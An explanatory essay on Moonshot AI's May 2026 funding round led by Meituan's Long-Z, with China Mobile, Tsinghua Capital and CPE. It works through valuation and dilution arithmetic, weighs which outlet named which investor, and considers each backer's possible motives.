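# Meituan, China Mobile and Tsinghua Capital as backers of Moonshot AI's May 2026 round

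## Moonshot AI and the May 2026 funding round

Moonshot AI is a Beijing company that builds large language models (AI systems that read and write text) and offers them under the name Kimi. In May 2026 news outlets reported that it was raising about $2 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion. Long-Z Investments, the venture capital arm of the Chinese food delivery company Meituan, led the deal. China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms operator, took part, as did two investment firms, Tsinghua Capital and CPE Yuanfeng (CPE). Meituan's and China Mobile's reasons for wanting shares in an AI laboratory depend partly on how much each of them bought, at what price, and in which company.

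### The company and its models

Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot in March 2023 with Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin, both former classmates at Tsinghua University in Beijing, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot AI’s $20bn valuation seals one of China’s fastest AI funding trajectories* (2026). Yang holds a doctorate in machine learning, did research at Google and Meta, and taught at Tsinghua. Moonshot released the Kimi chatbot in October 2023. Kimi's selling point was that it could process up to 200,000 Chinese characters at once, according to Sacra's *Moonshot AI*, so users could submit a very long legal document without splitting it up.

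Moonshot at first kept the models behind Kimi private. In early 2025, its rival DeepSeek released R1, a capable model that anyone could download, which drew much of the attention away from Kimi. Song reports in *Moonshot AI raises $2 billion at valuation above $20 billion*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Jiemian, that Moonshot cut back its advertising. Verdict's *Chinese chatbot maker Moonshot AI secures $2bn new funding* adds that the company began to publish its own models, most notably K2 in July 2025.

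K2 and its successors are open-weight models. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it has learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines and adapt it. The training data and training details usually stay private. Kimi K2.6, the current version when the May round took shape, has about 1 trillion parameters, split among 384 "experts", smaller networks that each specialise in certain tasks. *Open-source AI developer Moonshot AI raises $2B at $20B+ valuation* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) has a short description. Few people own the hardware to run a model of this size, so Moonshot can still earn money from chatbot subscriptions and from developers who pay to send requests to models on its servers.

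### How a funding round sets a price

A young company that needs cash usually raises it by selling new shares to a group of investors. One of them, the lead investor, usually negotiates the price and terms, and the others accept them. The lead does not have to supply most of the money.

The two sides settle on what the company is worth before the new cash arrives, which is the pre-money valuation. Adding the cash gives the post-money valuation, and the new investors' combined stake is their money divided by the post-money figure:

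post-money valuation = pre-money valuation + new money

new investors' stake = new money ÷ post-money valuation

Suppose Moonshot had 900 shares before the May round and everyone agreed the company was worth $18 billion, or $20 million a share. (The true number of shares is certainly far larger, but it doesn't affect the result.) To raise $2 billion, Moonshot would issue 100 new shares. There would then be 1,000 shares worth $20 billion in total, and the new investors would own 10% of them. Someone with 90 of the old shares would go from owning 10% of the company to 9% without selling any, which is called dilution. That shareholder loses no money at the moment of the deal, since the 90 shares are worth $1.8 billion before and after, but has less say in the company and a smaller claim on its later growth.

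News reports often don't specify whether a valuation is from before or after the investment. For Moonshot's next round, in the summer of 2026, Sacra's profile gives $35 billion and The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* gives $31.5 billion. The difference is exactly the $3.5 billion that Moonshot raised. For the May round, several reports explicitly give $20 billion, or slightly more, as the value after the investment. The $18 billion figure comes from subtracting the investment from $20 billion.

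A valuation also covers only the price. Investors in private companies commonly negotiate other rights, such as a board seat, a veto over certain decisions, or repayment ahead of other shareholders if the company is sold. These rights could matter more than the price to a buyer like Meituan or China Mobile, which has its own business to consider. Neither side had disclosed the terms of Long-Z's investment when The Next Web wrote about it.

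### Which company the shares belong to

Moonshot consists of a holding company in the Cayman Islands and, beneath it, an operating company in Beijing. Foreign funds and many Chinese venture investors held their shares through the holding company. The operating company employs the staff and earns the revenue.

The arrangement is common among Chinese start-ups, and it makes their ownership hard for outsiders to determine. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a study of Chinese AI companies' corporate filings, explains that the holding company files nothing in China and that its list of shareholders is generally not public. The operating company in Beijing does have to file, and in August 2026 it had thirteen direct shareholders. But its register shows only their stakes in the Beijing company. Yang holds 51.8% of that company, for instance, but this figure does not show Yang's share of the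 whole group, which the investors were valuing at $20 billion.

Moonshot told its shareholders in an email in the week of 19 May that it would dismantle the offshore layer of its corporate structure, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi creator Moonshot revamps corporate structure to prepare for Hong Kong IPO* (2026). The May investors were therefore buying into a group that was about to restructure, and the news reports on the round do not specify which of the two companies they received shares in.

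### From the first reports to the closing

On 6 May 2026, the Chinese business outlet LatePost reported that Moonshot was close to completing a $2 billion round at a valuation of more than $20 billion. Bloomberg published much the same story that day. TechNode's *Kimi reportedly nears $2 billion funding round at over $20 billion valuation* (2026) covers the main points in English.

On 7 May, Huafeng Capital (also known as HF Capital), a financial advisory firm that had advised some of the investors, announced the deal on the Chinese social network WeChat. It put the sum at about $2 billion and the valuation at more than $20 billion, and said Moonshot's annual recurring revenue (a month's subscription and usage income, scaled up to a year) had passed $200 million in April. On those figures, the valuation was about a hundred times annual recurring revenue. Bloomberg now reported that Moonshot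 "has raised" the money, in a story The Edge Singapore republished as *Kimi chatbot maker Moonshot AI valued at US$20 bil in Meituan-led round*. A Long-Z representative confirmed to Bloomberg that the firm was taking part. Moonshot did not respond.

In one day, the deal had gone from being reported as nearly done to being reported as done, and the main new development was a post by an adviser on the buyers' side. Later reports again described the round as unfinished. On 19 May, Yicai Global (2026), citing the financial news service Cailianshe, described it as ongoing and nearing completion, though China Mobile was already on Moonshot's latest list of shareholders. On 8 June, a month after Huafeng's announcement, Bloomberg's *China's Moonshot AI Seeks $30 Billion Value in New Funding Talks* (2026) cited people familiar with the matter as saying that Moonshot was still on the verge of closing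 the Meituan-led round.

The South China Morning Post gave a different account on the same day. *Moonshot AI eyes US$30 billion valuation as China’s AI race intensifies* (Jiang, 2026) reported that Moonshot had completed the round in May, citing Huafeng, which had since removed details of the transaction from its WeChat post. Some months later, *Chinese AI firm Moonshot files confidentially for Hong Kong IPO, sources say*, published in The Straits Times, reported that Reuters had seen a fund-raising document according to which Moonshot had raised more than $2 billion in May.

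None of these reports gives a closing date. The two versions may not conflict, because a funding round has no single moment of completion. Investors first sign a contract, then pay and receive their shares once certain conditions are met, sometimes in several batches. An adviser might well call the deal complete at signing, while people close to the company would wait for the last payment. If so, the investors committed in May and the paperwork ran into June. This is a guess, but it fits everything except a strict reading of "completed", and it would explain why China Mobile was on the shareholder list while the round was still open. Huafeng gave no public reason for taking the details down. The removal does not show that they were wrong, since the later fund-raising document gives the same size and month.

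### Who named which investor

The four names at the head of this section do not all rest on the same evidence. LatePost named Long-Z, China Mobile and CPE. So did Bloomberg in its first report, which added only that "other institutions" were participating. Tsinghua Capital came in with Huafeng's post a day later. TechCrunch picked the name up from there, and iAfrica's *China's Moonshot AI Raises $2 Billion at $20 Billion Valuation* repeats its account. Yicai Global (2026) and Song also relied on Huafeng, but they call the firm Tsing Ventures. (Readers of Jiemian's English page may be puzzled to find the news credited to "China Peakedness", which looks like a machine's attempt to translate the name Huafeng.)

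| Who named the investors | Long-Z or Meituan | China Mobile | CPE | Tsinghua Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatePost, in TechNode | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Bloomberg's first report, in The Next Web | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Huafeng's post, in iAfrica | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Fund-raising document, in The Straits Times | yes | yes | yes | no |

Huafeng is therefore the only known source for the claim that Tsinghua Capital took part in the round. I would not give much weight to the gaps in the other rows, since Bloomberg and Reuters both presented their lists as partial, and an adviser to some of the buyers is well placed to know about a smaller buyer. Still, Long-Z has confirmed its own participation and independent reports agree on China Mobile and CPE, while the only evidence for Tsinghua Capital is one post, parts of which its author later deleted.

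Reports differ slightly on which China Mobile entity invested. The Standard's *China AI startup Moonshot AI hits US$20 bln valuation*, a summary of mainland press reports, names "an investment firm of China Mobile" as the buyer, while most other outlets name only China Mobile. Both can be right, because large state-owned companies often invest through a subsidiary or a fund.

### What the money bought

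The round raised $2 billion at a post-money valuation of $20 billion, so the new shares together make up 10% of Moonshot. This assumes that the whole $2 billion bought newly issued shares, which is consistent with the reports, all of which describe the money as raised by the company. If some of it instead bought shares from earlier shareholders, the investors would still own about 10%, but Moonshot would have received less cash and its other shareholders would have been diluted less.

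Long-Z's part is the only one with a figure attached. The Standard gives it as $200 million and The Next Web as more than $200 million. That is a tenth of the round and about 1% of the company:

$200 million ÷ $2 billion = 10% of the round

$200 million ÷ $20 billion = 1% of Moonshot

One percent is a small holding for the investor named in the deal. By itself, it would not give Meituan control of Moonshot. If Long-Z has influence over the company, that influence must come from the undisclosed terms, the commercial relationship, or shares it bought earlier.

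The other investors supplied about $1.8 billion, but their individual amounts are not public. If China Mobile, Tsinghua Capital and CPE had each invested as much as Long-Z, the four together would have supplied $800 million, leaving $1.2 billion unaccounted for. So either at least one of the three invested considerably more than Long-Z, the lead investor, or unnamed investors supplied most of the round, or both. Either way, the list of four investors does not show where most of the money came from.

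Chinese filings have not established how much each backer invested in the May round. WireScreen published an analysis of the Beijing company's register as of 6 August, but a stake in that company cannot be converted into a sum invested in the round without knowing what happened in the Cayman layer of the corporate structure. A listing prospectus would normally set out the main shareholders and what they paid, but Moonshot filed for its Hong Kong listing confidentially.

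### From $4.3 billion to $20 billion

Moonshot's valuation grew much more slowly before the end of 2025. Alibaba led a $1 billion round in February 2024 that valued the company at $2.5 billion, and later that year it was valued at about $3 billion. Moonshot raised $500 million at a $4.3 billion valuation at the end of 2025, then another $700 million at $10 billion early in 2026. By May it was valued at $20 billion, more than four and a half times its valuation about five months earlier.

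The accounts agree more on these steps than on their dates. The Standard dates the $4.3 billion valuation to November 2025, Sacra to December, and TechNode's *Kimi reaches $30 billion valuation after sixfold increase in half a year* (2026) to the end of December. LatePost seems to have counted the same $500 million as raised in January, when the press heard of it. According to LatePost, Moonshot completed three rounds totaling $1.9 billion in January and February, and the May round brought the total to $3.9 billion in less than six months.

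That total takes some reconstruction. The $500 million and the $700 million make $1.2 billion, and GMT8 Press' *Income in the past 20 days exceeds the full year* (2026) reported on 23 February that Moonshot had raised just over that amount in consecutive rounds. About $700 million is then missing from LatePost's $1.9 billion:

$0.5 billion + $0.7 billion + about $0.7 billion + $2.0 billion = $3.9 billion

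The third item must have come in during the last days of February, or else the earlier count left it out. None of the accounts gives its price. If the $500 million were separate from LatePost's three rounds, the six-month total would be $4.4 billion, which nobody reports. The rounds are hard to count partly because one negotiation can bring in money several times. Bloomberg described Moonshot as looking for another $1 billion "in an expanded round" after the $700 million, and whether an expansion counts as a new round is largely a matter of judgment.

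On 26 March Bloomberg reported that Moonshot was seeking up to $1 billion at a valuation of about $18 billion, according to BroadChain's *Kimi's parent company Moonshot AI considers Hong Kong IPO* (2026). That valuation matches the pre-money figure for May. The May round was probably the March one expanded to twice its planned size, at a price the two sides had already more or less agreed on. If so, the strong demand in April and May increased the amount Moonshot raised but not its price per share. This inference is weaker if the $18 billion in March was a post-money figure, which the summary does not specify.

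The jump in Moonshot's valuation from $4.3 billion to $20 billion also overstates what earlier shareholders gained, because part of the new value is the cash that came in. An investor who owned 1% at the $4.3 billion valuation had a stake worth $43 million. Moonshot sold about 7% of the company in the round at $10 billion and 10% in the May round, if both valuations are post-money. That would dilute the investor's stake to 0.84% (1% × 0.93 × 0.90), worth about $167 million at $20 billion. This is a little less than four times the stake's original value, and the $700 million raised at an unknown price would reduce it somewhat further.

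Investors in the May round could compare Moonshot's price with the market values of two listed rivals. Zhipu and MiniMax, which also develop large language models, had listed in Hong Kong in January, and on the day of Huafeng's post they closed at roughly $55.9 billion and $33 billion, according to iAfrica. The Star's *China’s Moonshot AI raises US$500 million in latest funding round* (2026) reported that Yang had written to staff around the turn of the year that Moonshot was "in no rush" to list. By late March it was talking to banks about an offering, according to China Daily's *Moonshot is said to consider Hong Kong IPO as AI stocks flourish* (2026). An investor who thought Moonshot was at least as good as MiniMax could therefore see $20 billion as a discount and hope to sell on the public market in perhaps a year. Meituan and China Mobile, like any private equity firm, could have invested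 for this reason without any strategic motive.

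## Meituan, the lead investor

Meituan runs an app that people in China use to order meals, groceries and medicine, book hotels, and buy vouchers for restaurants and hair salons. Morningstar estimates in its company profile, *Meituan*, that the company was still China's largest food delivery platform as of April 2026. Wang Xing is its chairman and chief executive.

### How Meituan earns its money

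Meituan charges for deliveries, takes a commission from the businesses that sell through the app, and sells them advertising. It also buys and resells some goods, mainly groceries. The figures below come from Meituan's *Announcement of the Results* for the first half of 2026.

| Type of revenue | What it covers | January to June 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant services | Commissions and advertising | RMB80.4 billion | 41% |
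| Delivery services | Fees for deliveries | RMB52.8 billion | 27% |
| Product sales | Groceries, medicine and alcohol that Meituan sells itself | RMB47.6 billion | 24% |
| Other | Mixed, including interest | RMB14.8 billion | 8% |

The largest revenue line depends on people browsing Meituan's app. Restaurants pay for a better position in the app because customers choose their dinner there, and that position would be worth much less if customers chose somewhere else.

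Meituan splits its business into two segments. Core local commerce (delivery, vouchers, hotels and travel) brought in 72% of revenue in 2025, according to Morningstar. The rest came from what Meituan calls new initiatives, mainly its grocery chain Xiaoxiang Supermarket and Keeta, its delivery service in Hong Kong, the Middle East and Brazil.

### A price war and a partial recovery

Meituan negotiated the Moonshot deal at a bad time for its business. The online retailer JD.com had entered food delivery in 2025, and the competition badly hurt Meituan's profits, according to *外賣大戰降溫 美團Q3轉虧為盈*, an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Meituan lost RMB18.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025 alone.

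Meituan was still losing money early in 2026. Its *Announcement of the Results for the Three Months Ended March 31, 2026* (2026) shows a loss of RMB6.8 billion, compared with a profit of RMB10.1 billion a year earlier. Revenue had grown by 5.6% and spending on sales and marketing by 51%. After the subsidies eased, Meituan made a profit of RMB2.2 billion in the second quarter and RMB2.1 billion in the third, on revenue of RMB115.6 billion. It still lost about RMB2.6 billion over the nine months.

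Despite this, Meituan could easily fund Long-Z's $200 million investment, which is RMB1.4 billion at about seven yuan to the dollar. At the end of June, Meituan held more than a hundred times that amount, RMB168 billion, in cash and short-term investments, though it also owed about RMB89 billion in loans and notes. An investment team could make a purchase of this size as part of its ordinary work, without top management needing a strategic reason for it.

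### Long-Z and its holdings

Meituan set up Long-Z in 2017, with Zhu Yonghua as founding partner. The firm first became known for backing consumer brands such as the drinks chain Mixue. It has recently turned to technology, and according to The Next Web, it quietly built positions across Chinese AI over the 18 months before the Moonshot round.

The reports on that round do not specify whose money Long-Z used. It could have been Meituan's own cash or come from a fund with outside investors, who would then be owed part of any profit. Two different figures for Meituan's stake in the robot maker Unitree hint at the second possibility. *美團利潤飆七成屬「發水」？*, from the Hong Kong news site HK01, counts three Meituan-linked vehicles among Unitree's shareholders, including Chengdu Longzhu (Longzhu is Long-Z's Chinese name), and puts their combined stake at about 9.65%. Meituan's half-year results give 7.61%.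 Perhaps one of the vehicles manages outside money and Meituan leaves it out of its own figure. The difference could also have another cause, such as the date or the method of counting.

Meituan's list of its main holdings does not show which ones Long-Z manages. At the end of June, the holdings included 12.66% of Li Auto, an electric car maker, 7.61% of Unitree, and 3.86% of Zhipu, which now trades as Z.AI. Zhipu competes directly with Moonshot, and WireScreen lists Meituan among the investors that bought in before Zhipu's Hong Kong listing in January 2026.

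The Zhipu stake has risen sharply in value. Meituan holds it in a class of investments whose changes in value are recorded on the balance sheet but not counted in profit. That class gained RMB7.6 billion in the first quarter and RMB22.2 billion in the second, and Zhipu is the only holding Meituan names in explaining either gain. The half-year gain was RMB22.5 billion after tax, while Meituan's entire business lost RMB4.7 billion over the same period. Meituan values its Zhipu shares at a discount to the market price because a lock-up still prevents it from selling them freely.

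Long-Z was therefore considering an investment in Moonshot a few months after Meituan had seen that a listing could raise the value of a stake in a Chinese AI laboratory.

### Whether Meituan was already a shareholder

Meituan was probably already a Moonshot shareholder before the May 2026 round. Chinese press reports named it among the investors in Moonshot's February 2024 round, which Alibaba led, but didn't give an amount. Later sources do little to confirm or refute this. KrASIA lists Meituan as a shareholder, but in an article from the summer of 2026, when the May round would already have made it one. WireScreen does not list Meituan among the owners of Moonshot's Beijing company, but an investor that held its shares through the Cayman Islands company would not appear there.

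One account of the May round, however, might imply that Long-Z was a new shareholder. *Moonshot AI (月之暗面) Completes $2 Billion Funding Round*, Zhang's item for the research firm EqualOcean, names Long-Z as the lead and separately mentions "several existing shareholders who increased their stakes". But a writer would single out the lead investor in any case, and Meituan itself could have bought the 2024 shares while Long-Z bought the 2026 shares.

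The 1% that Long-Z acquired in May is therefore best read as the Meituan group's minimum stake. How much the older shares add is unknown.

### Meituan's own AI

In June 2023, Meituan bought Light Years Beyond, a start-up that Meituan co-founder Wang Huiwen had set up early that year to build large language models. Wang had stepped back within months for health reasons. Meituan paid about RMB2.1 billion for the whole company, more than Long-Z later paid for 1% of Moonshot.

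Meituan has its own family of models, LongCat. The first large one, released in 2025, is an open-weight model with about 560 billion parameters, roughly half the size of Kimi K2.6. By the third quarter of 2025, Meituan had combined LongCat with restaurant industry data to make tools for restaurant owners, according to HK01's *美團第三季經調整轉虧160.1億人幣 遜預期 料末季虧損趨勢延續*. The company was also testing an assistant app, Xiaomei, and had added another assistant to the main Meituan app.

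The in-app assistant, Xiaotuan, has since become the one Meituan talks about most. It helps people search for local services, and a health version lets them get medical advice, buy medicine and book appointments. Meituan reported in August that use of Xiaotuan had grown and that this had led people to spend more time on the app, but it published no numbers.

By the end of March 2026, more than 700,000 restaurants had used Meituan's Smart Manager tool, and more than 300,000 other shops and services had used its Digital Staff tool. In the second quarter, Meituan added AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, for restaurants, clinics, hotels and other trades on its CatPaw platform. By the third quarter, it was also promoting Miaoshou, a workbench that can analyse a shop's business and handle its customer reviews.

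Meituan spent RMB22.4 billion on research and development in the first nine months of 2026, and it attributes the growth in that spending mainly to AI. Long-Z's investment in Moonshot equals about 6% of that research and development spending. According to etnet's *美團*, a Hong Kong report on the November results, Wang Xing expects capital spending on AI to fall in 2027 because Meituan has already ordered part of the computing capacity it will need.

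### Wang Xinyu on Kimi

Wang Xinyu is the only Long-Z partner whose remarks on the investment have reached the press. Zhang reports that Wang said Kimi's annual recurring revenue passed $100 million in early March 2026 and $200 million by April, as Moonshot updated its models from K2.5 to K2.6. Zhang attributes the growth to paying subscribers and to developers' use of Kimi through its API (the interface other companies' software uses to send requests to the model).

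The attribution to Wang is not very reliable. EqualOcean's page has the label "AI Author" beside Zhang's name and makes at least one serious error, converting $3.9 billion into more than 37.6 billion yuan instead of around 27 billion. The revenue numbers are better supported, since The Next Web reports the same doubling over the same two months, though it doesn't mention Wang.

The remarks, if Wang made them, are about sales growth, which a financial investor would stress. In Zhang's account, Wang does not mention food delivery, Meituan's app or any joint product. This is weak evidence of a financial motive, because a partner speaking on the day of a deal has good reason to praise the company's sales and no reason to reveal a commercial plan.

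### From $20 billion to about $50 billion

Moonshot's valuation kept rising after May. In July it raised $3.5 billion, roughly twice the most it had first sought, which took its valuation from $31.5 billion to $35 billion, TechNode reported. The company then released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and daily sales increased sixfold. By 5 August it had opened another round at a $50 billion valuation, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly opens pre-IPO round at $50 billion valuation* (2026). In early October, Bloomberg reported via The Straits Times that this last private round had closed at about $50 billion.

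Moonshot's revenue grew faster than its valuation. By October, annual recurring revenue had reached $1 billion, so a valuation of $50 billion was about fifty times that figure, half the multiple in May.

For Long-Z's gain on paper, the pre-money valuations are the ones to use, since Long-Z already held its shares when the later money came in. Starting with the 1% it bought for $200 million in May:

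value in July = 1% × $31.5 billion = $315 million

stake after the July dilution = $315 million ÷ $35 billion = 0.9%

value in the next round = 0.9% × $50 billion = $450 million

The investment has more than doubled in about five months, for a gain of $250 million. Multiplying the original 1% by $50 billion would overstate the stake's value, at $500 million, because the shares Moonshot issued in July diluted it. The $250 million figure assumes that all shares are equal and that Moonshot issued no others in between, for instance to staff. If the later investors got extra rights, the price they paid may overstate what Long-Z's shares would sell for.

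The $450 million also assumes that the October figure of $50 billion was pre-money, which Bloomberg's story does not specify. It was probably pre-money, because the plan in July was for a pre-money value of $50 billion, according to KrASIA and TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly plans final pre-IPO round at $50 billion valuation* (2026), and the October story also gives the summer round's pre-money value, $31.5 billion. However, Bloomberg's $20 billion figure in May was post-money. If the October figure was too, the new money must be subtracted first. With $2 billion of new money, for example, Long-Z's shares would be worth 0.9% of $48 billion, or $432 million.

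Meituan may have difficulty turning the gain into cash. Chinese regulators have begun a data-security review of Moonshot, and its listing date could slip. Of the ten largest share offerings in Hong Kong since July, only two were trading above their issue price in early October, according to *Moonshot AI vor dem Börsengang* (2026), an article on the Swiss financial site finanzen.ch. Shares in Unitree, another company Meituan has invested in, recently lost nearly half their value in their first nine days of trading.

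### Looking for Moonshot in Meituan's accounts

Meituan does not mention Moonshot in its half-year results. This is unsurprising, since the accounts end on 30 June, before the July round closed, and $200 million is small by Meituan's standards.

The RMB1.4 billion purchase could be included in either of two classes of investments on Meituan's balance sheet. The class that includes Zhipu grew from RMB3.2 billion to RMB36.4 billion in six months, about RMB3.4 billion more than the reported gains explain. Another class, whose changes in value do count towards profit, grew by RMB1.7 billion, about RMB1.3 billion more than its gains. Sales and currency movements also affect these totals, so the unexplained growth need not match the purchase exactly. Meituan could equally hold the investment through a fund that it accounts for in some other way.

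There is also no visible gain on Meituan's older Moonshot shares, though Moonshot's valuation doubled between the early 2026 round, at $10 billion, and the May round. The class of investments whose gains and losses count toward profit gained only RMB55 million in the second quarter. Either Meituan's older stake is very small, or losses elsewhere cancelled the gain, or Meituan keeps the shares in the same class as its Zhipu stake, where a gain of a few hundred million yuan would be hard to see among amounts in the billions.

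Meituan reported RMB3.5 billion of "other gains" that quarter, partly from investments. According to the half-year notes, RMB1.5 billion of such gains came from disposals of stakes, including cases where a company diluted Meituan's holding by issuing new shares. A rise in the price of Moonshot shares that Meituan still owned would not normally be included in that figure. The July round fell in the third quarter. 聯合新聞網 and etnet attribute that quarter's profit to the recovery in food delivery and do not mention Moonshot. At the July price, the gain since May would have been $115 million, or about RMB0.8 billion. That would be a noticeable part of a quarterly profit of RMB2.1 billion, if it was counted in profit at all.

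### What Meituan might want from Moonshot

Four explanations are plausible, and each would leave different traces.

| Possible motive | What would show it | Found by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial return | A rising valuation, similar bets on rival laboratories, a profitable sale | The first two; no sale |
| Access to models | A supply contract, early access, reserved computing capacity | None reported |
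| Protection against AI assistants | Meituan orders inside Kimi, an exclusivity clause, a board seat | None reported |
| Buying Kimi's services | A purchase contract, a Meituan product that runs on Kimi | None reported |

Some blanks in the last column are more informative than others. Moonshot and Long-Z have kept their terms private, so a contract or a board seat could exist without outsiders knowing. But millions of users and most of the Chinese technology press would have noticed a product that let people order dinner from Meituan inside Kimi.

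The case for a financial motive is the best documented. Meituan already owned part of Zhipu, a competitor of Moonshot, so backing both makes more sense for an investor seeking exposure to the whole field than for a company seeking one AI laboratory as its partner. In the first half of 2026, the class of investments that includes Zhipu gained RMB29.8 billion before tax, about 17 times the whole paper gain on the Moonshot shares by October. After that result, another laboratory heading for a Hong Kong listing would have looked attractive on financial grounds alone. This evidence doesn't rule out a second motive.

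**Access to Kimi's models** is a weaker reason to invest, because Meituan can download them. Moonshot released the weights of K2.6 in April and of K3 in July, and Meituan has the engineers and computing capacity to run them. It also has its own LongCat models. Downloading the weights would not, however, give Meituan priority on Moonshot's own computing capacity. KrASIA reports that Moonshot stopped taking new consumer subscriptions on 19 July, two days after K3 came out, because demand had strained that capacity. A promise of reserved capacity, or of a new model some weeks before its public release, would be useful at such a time, but no report mentions one.

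The worry is that AI assistants could reduce Meituan's revenue. If someone asks a chatbot to order noodles for two and it chooses the restaurant, Meituan might still deliver the food and earn its delivery fee and commission. But the customer never opens the Meituan app, so restaurants have no reason to pay for a good position in it to reach that customer. The company behind the chatbot could sell restaurants a good position in the chatbot instead, or send the order to one of Meituan's rivals.

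Meituan's finance chief, Chen Shaohui, told analysts in November that the next stage of competition would be less about traffic and more about winning and keeping good customers, partly by using AI to serve them, according to etnet. Meituan is also running a pilot with Xiaowei, the AI assistant in Tencent's messaging app WeChat. Wang Xing said the two companies were first perfecting the complete service inside WeChat, and that combining WeChat's AI with Meituan's shops and couriers could bring in new demand, according to *美团王兴：与微信小微合作按计划推进，预计明年 AI 资本开支将低于今年*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Meituan is thus prepared to work through another company's assistant when that assistant has enough users. Neither company has disclosed who would sell the advertising in such an arrangement.

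The Moonshot stake does little to protect Meituan here. With one percent of the votes, Meituan cannot stop Kimi from sending its users to Alibaba, which competes with Meituan in deliveries and is itself a Moonshot shareholder. The stake is also too small to be a useful hedge against assistants damaging Meituan's main business. HK01 put Meituan's market value at more than HK$440 billion (about $56 billion) at the end of August. A 1% fall would cost its shareholders $560 million, over twice the paper gain on Moonshot. The shares would protect Meituan only if they came with other rights, such as an agreement that Kimi send its food orders to Meituan, or a board seat that gave Meituan early warning of such deals.

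The remaining possibility is that Meituan means to become a **Kimi customer**. Meituan presents Xiaotuan and its merchant tools as its own, and in 2025 it described the restaurant tools as built on LongCat. It could still use Kimi for particular jobs, such as writing software, as many large companies mix models. Moonshot would gain a good deal from the business. API sales made up more than 70% of its revenue in the summer, according to KrASIA, and at the pace of early 2026 Meituan will spend about $4.2 billion on research and development this year. If 1% of that went to Kimi, Moonshot would receive $42 million, or 14% of its annual recurring revenue in June. Moonshot might well have accepted a modest investment from Meituan in the hope of such orders. Companies that list in Hong Kong normally describe their largest customers in the prospectus, sometimes without naming them, so Moonshot's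 may show whether Meituan is one.

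## China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms operator

Unlike Meituan, China Mobile can offer Moonshot a national network of data centres and more than a billion phone customers. Its controlling owner, the Chinese central government, also has its own plans for AI. By early December 2026, however, China Mobile and Moonshot had not announced any cooperation. The deal closest to what commentators had predicted for the two companies was between China Mobile and Moonshot's rival, Zhipu.

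### The government as owner

The name China Mobile refers to two companies. China Mobile Limited, which is listed in Hong Kong and Shanghai, runs the networks. Its state-owned parent, China Mobile Communications Group (CMCC), held 68.67% of the listed company at the end of June, according to China Mobile's *Interim Report 2026* (2026), and public investors own the rest.

The central government acts as CMCC's owner through the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC). SASAC sets targets for companies like CMCC, assesses their managers against them and must approve some of their investments. The Communist Party chooses the most senior executives, and a Party committee inside each company discusses major decisions before the board votes on them. This gives the government strong influence over the company's general direction, but officials do not necessarily approve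 every purchase, and China Mobile could well have decided on a minority stake in a start-up by itself.

The government has published broad instructions on AI, but none telling China Mobile to invest in Moonshot. In February 2024 SASAC told the companies it supervises to make AI a priority, build computing centres and open up their own operations as places to use the technology. That December it encouraged them to set up venture capital funds, and said it would judge each fund on its whole portfolio instead of on single failures. In 2026 seven ministries issued a 2026–2028 plan for "AI + information and communications", which the law firm Merits & Tree lists in its June 2026 newsletter, *植德投融资简报*.

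Even without pressure from SASAC, China Mobile would have had a commercial reason to look at AI companies, because its phone business is shrinking. Revenue from communications services fell by 5.7% in the first half of 2026, to RMB350.4 billion, while revenue from computing services (data centres and cloud) rose by 14%, to RMB52.9 billion. Net profit for the first nine months fell by 7.9%, to RMB106.2 billion, according to The Standard's *China Mobile profit down 7.9pc for first three quarters*.

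### Which part of China Mobile invested

Neither the amount invested nor the name of the investment firm that The Standard mentioned is public. The firm may be China Mobile Investment Holdings, a subsidiary of the listed company. It may also be the fund that the Chinese press calls China Mobile's "chain-leader fund", after the government's term for a state-owned company that coordinates an industry's supply chain. An October article on Sina, *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026), compares this fund's AI investments with those of two other national funds and lists Moonshot among its keywords. The fund is therefore a plausible investor, but one of the other two could equally have made the Moonshot investment.

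Fundable, a deal database, also lists Moonshot in its *China Mobile* profile as an investment of a "China Mobile Fund". It describes the fund as managed by the State Development and Investment Corporation, another state-owned company, and says it was founded in 1997 and has more than 10,000 staff. The founding date and staff count clearly belong to the phone company, so the profile is weak evidence of who the buyer was.

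Corporate filings put a rough ceiling on the stake, if China Mobile holds it through Moonshot's operating company in Beijing. WireScreen traced 1.3% of that company to SASAC by following ownership through intermediate funds. Suppose all of this came through China Mobile Limited, and that SASAC owns the whole of CMCC:

China Mobile's stake in the Beijing company = 1.3% ÷ 68.67% = 1.9%

Other companies under SASAC may account for part of the 1.3%, which would make China Mobile's share smaller. But WireScreen also counts state enterprises separately, at 4.5%, and it may have put China Mobile there without tracing the holding up to SASAC. In that case, China Mobile's share could be as high as 4.5%. If China Mobile bought its shares through the Cayman Islands company, neither figure would include them.

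The May round gives a looser limit. Long-Z supplied $200 million of the $2 billion, so China Mobile can have invested at most $1.8 billion, which would buy 9% of Moonshot. The true amount is probably far lower, since CPE and others also invested. China Mobile could have afforded any of these sums, as it had RMB53.9 billion (about $7.9 billion) left in the first half of the year after paying for its operations and equipment.

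### Its own models and its other bets

Like Meituan, China Mobile develops its own AI models, called Jiutian. Version 4.1 handles images as well as text. China Mobile's researchers published 1,061 articles on AI between 2014 and 2024, according to ETO's *China Mobile Communications*, a profile in a database of companies active in AI research. Lingxi, the company's assistant for phone customers, has more than 130 million monthly users.

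China Mobile also sells access to models through a platform called MoMA (Mixture of Models and Agents). Customers connect to MoMA once to use many models, and the platform can choose a suitable one for each request. This year China Mobile set up a Token Office to coordinate the business. Tokens are the pieces of words that models read and write, and suppliers usually charge by the token. MoMA becomes more useful as it offers more good models, so China Mobile has reason to want Kimi on it, whether or not Kimi competes with Jiutian.

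The other investments that Fundable lists are mostly in hardware. They include Kunlun Core, which designs AI chips; Xizhi Technology, which works on chips that compute with light; and Galaxy Bot, which makes robots. All three could supply China Mobile's data centres or sell through its networks. Moonshot would fit the pattern as a maker of software that runs on the chips. But a fund that only wanted to own promising Chinese technology companies might also have chosen these four.

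### Moonshot's shortage of computing

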